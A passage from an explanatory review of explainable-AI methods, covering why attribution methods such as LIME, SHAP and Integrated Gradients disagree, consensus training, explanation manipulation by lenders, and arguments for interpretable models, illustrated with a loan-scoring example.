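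A less drastic option is to show the conflict itself. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) displays LIME, two versions of SHAP and rules extracted from a random forest side by side. It presents contradictions as signals for experts to investigate using their knowledge of the subject. Three specialists who tried it found it useful for avoiding over-trust in predictions, though the one without a background in explainable AI had more trouble linking rules to attributions. Knowledge of the subject can reveal that a model has learned something odd, but it can't establish which explanation is faithful, because an explanation that looks odd may accurately describe the model.

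### Training models whose explanations agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, change the model itself, unlike the remedies so far, to make its explanations conflict less. While training a neural network, they penalise it both for wrong predictions and for low correlation between its gradient and Integrated Gradients explanations. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the weight given to agreement relative to accuracy.

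They tested this on three tabular datasets, including one on Californian housing. When training gave equal weight to accuracy and agreement, pairwise rank agreement on new housing data rose from 87 to 96 per cent between the gradient and Integrated Gradients. It rose from 56 to 79 per cent between SmoothGrad and LIME, although neither method was used in training. The networks became less accurate as the weight on agreement grew, but remained more accurate than logistic regression. On the electricity data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

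Agreement between explanations would be worthless if consensus training had made them uninformative. Schwarzschild and colleagues checked this by adding random features to the data. On the electricity dataset, LIME placed at least one random feature in its top five for 11.8 per cent of inputs after ordinary training and 9.1 per cent after consensus training, compared with over 98 per cent by chance. The explanations were therefore still informative about which features were useless, but the test doesn't show whether they ranked the useful ones correctly.

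The consensus-trained networks were closer to linear, as we should expect, since a linear model has the same gradient everywhere. But networks that became more linear through weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, showed almost no improvement in agreement.

The main drawback is that these explanations describe a different model. On the loan model, we can make all the methods agree by replacing the formula with its closest linear approximation, −1 + 2H + 2U + 3D + 2.5Q. Every method then gives 2, 2, 3 and 2.5. But with the cut-off still at 6, the lender would approve two kinds of applicant it used to deny and deny two it used to approve. Consensus training may still be worthwhile for a model in development, but it can't explain a decision an existing model has already made.

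### When the explainer gains from the choice

How much a disagreement matters depends on who chooses between the explanations. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt et al., 2022) distinguishes cooperative contexts from adversarial ones. In a cooperative context, a data scientist debugging her own company's model can compare several explanations and benefit from their differences. In an adversarial one, a loan applicant who suspects discrimination usually receives a single explanation, chosen by the lender, and may never learn that others existed.

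Bordt and colleagues argue that because no uniquely correct explanation exists, a provider can produce explanations that neither the applicant nor an examiner can contest, even without designing its model to deceive a particular explanation method.

In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou describe three ways to use this freedom without changing the model or the data. A provider can switch methods, change a method's settings, or rerun a randomised method until it gives a convenient result. Switching methods between applicants may attract attention because the format changes, but changing settings is harder to notice. On the loan model, for example, a wide LIME kernel keeps utilisation out of the top two reasons, which would help a lender hide that it had entered the wrong utilisation figure.

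Besides providers that want to avoid liability, Goethals and colleagues consider those that want to deter certain applicants or to show whichever explanation earns them the most money. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that tells a woman it would have approved her loan if she had a higher income, had been in her job ten years longer and had asked for much less, but doesn't tell her that it would also have approved the loan if she were a man.

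In all these cases the explanation can be technically correct, so a faithfulness test would not expose the provider. Giving applicants several explanations, or fixing the method, settings and reference input in advance, would help here, as it would with cherry-picked counterfactuals. These measures would do little for a company's own developers, who have no reason to mislead themselves.

### Whether to give up post-hoc explanation

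Some researchers would avoid these problems by not using opaque models for important decisions. Cynthia Rudin argues for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, and *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) turns the argument into practical advice. Machine learning was developed for low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting, where a few errors do little harm. For high-stakes decisions, the 2019 paper recommends always trying to build an interpretable model that is as accurate as the opaque one. According to the paper, most people never try, and it is unclear whether an opaque model is ever necessary.

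Suppose the lender in the loan example replaced its formula with a scorecard. It would give 3 points each for a short history and high utilisation, give 1 point each for a delinquency and recent inquiries, and deny anyone who scored above 6. This scorecard makes the same decision as the original formula for all sixteen possible applicants. It has no joint effects, so the gradient, occlusion, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all give 3, 3, 1 and 1.

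The original formula is also short enough to read, and the methods still disagree about it, so interpretability alone did not produce that agreement. Any readable model does let people check what an explanation claims. An equivalent scorecard is easy to find when there are only sixteen possible records, but much harder to find for a model that takes scans as input.

Haufe and colleagues add that simple models share some of the limits of post-hoc methods. The linear model X₁ + X₂ is very easy to read, but its weights don't show that X₂ is unrelated to the outcome. To find that out, we need to know how the features relate to each other in the data.

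*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends the use of post-hoc methods in scientific research. Oh distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the phenomenon it was trained on, and argues that an imperfect account of the model can still help researchers understand the phenomenon. Scientists often learn from simplified theories that are not strictly true. A post-hoc explanation can likewise suggest a hypothesis, provided that researchers treat the explanation as an approximation and test the hypothesis on the phenomenon itself.

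On this view, disagreement is a manageable problem. If two methods highlight different genes, a biologist has two hypotheses to test. Suppressor variables will produce some false leads, but experiments can rule them out. Oh limits this defence to accessible models used in science. It does not extend to the loan applicant, who wants to know about the lender's model itself, cannot run it, and has no later experiment to correct a misleading explanation.

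Haufe and colleagues would keep explanation methods but change how researchers develop them. They want researchers to state formally what problem an explanation should solve, then design a method, and then test it on data with known answers. They argue that many popular methods were designed before the problem was defined. LIME's inventors, for instance, never defined which features it ought to highlight, so "important" came to mean whatever LIME highlights. The journal version of Haufe and colleagues' paper, *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026), appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence*.

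This proposal would end some disagreements. If the problem is to find the feature i with the largest value of s(x) − s(x∖i), where x∖i is the applicant's record with that feature reset, occlusion solves it and Shapley values solve a different problem. But a formally stated problem isn't necessarily the one that matters to the applicant, and a lender could choose one that is precise but convenient for the lender.

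Stating some goals formally would show that existing methods lack the information needed to meet them. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that detecting whether a model relies on a shortcut, such as a watermark that happens to accompany one class of images, requires knowing the causal roles of the features and the outcome in the process that generated the data. Current attribution methods can't provide that knowledge, so choosing between them, averaging them or making them agree would not be enough.
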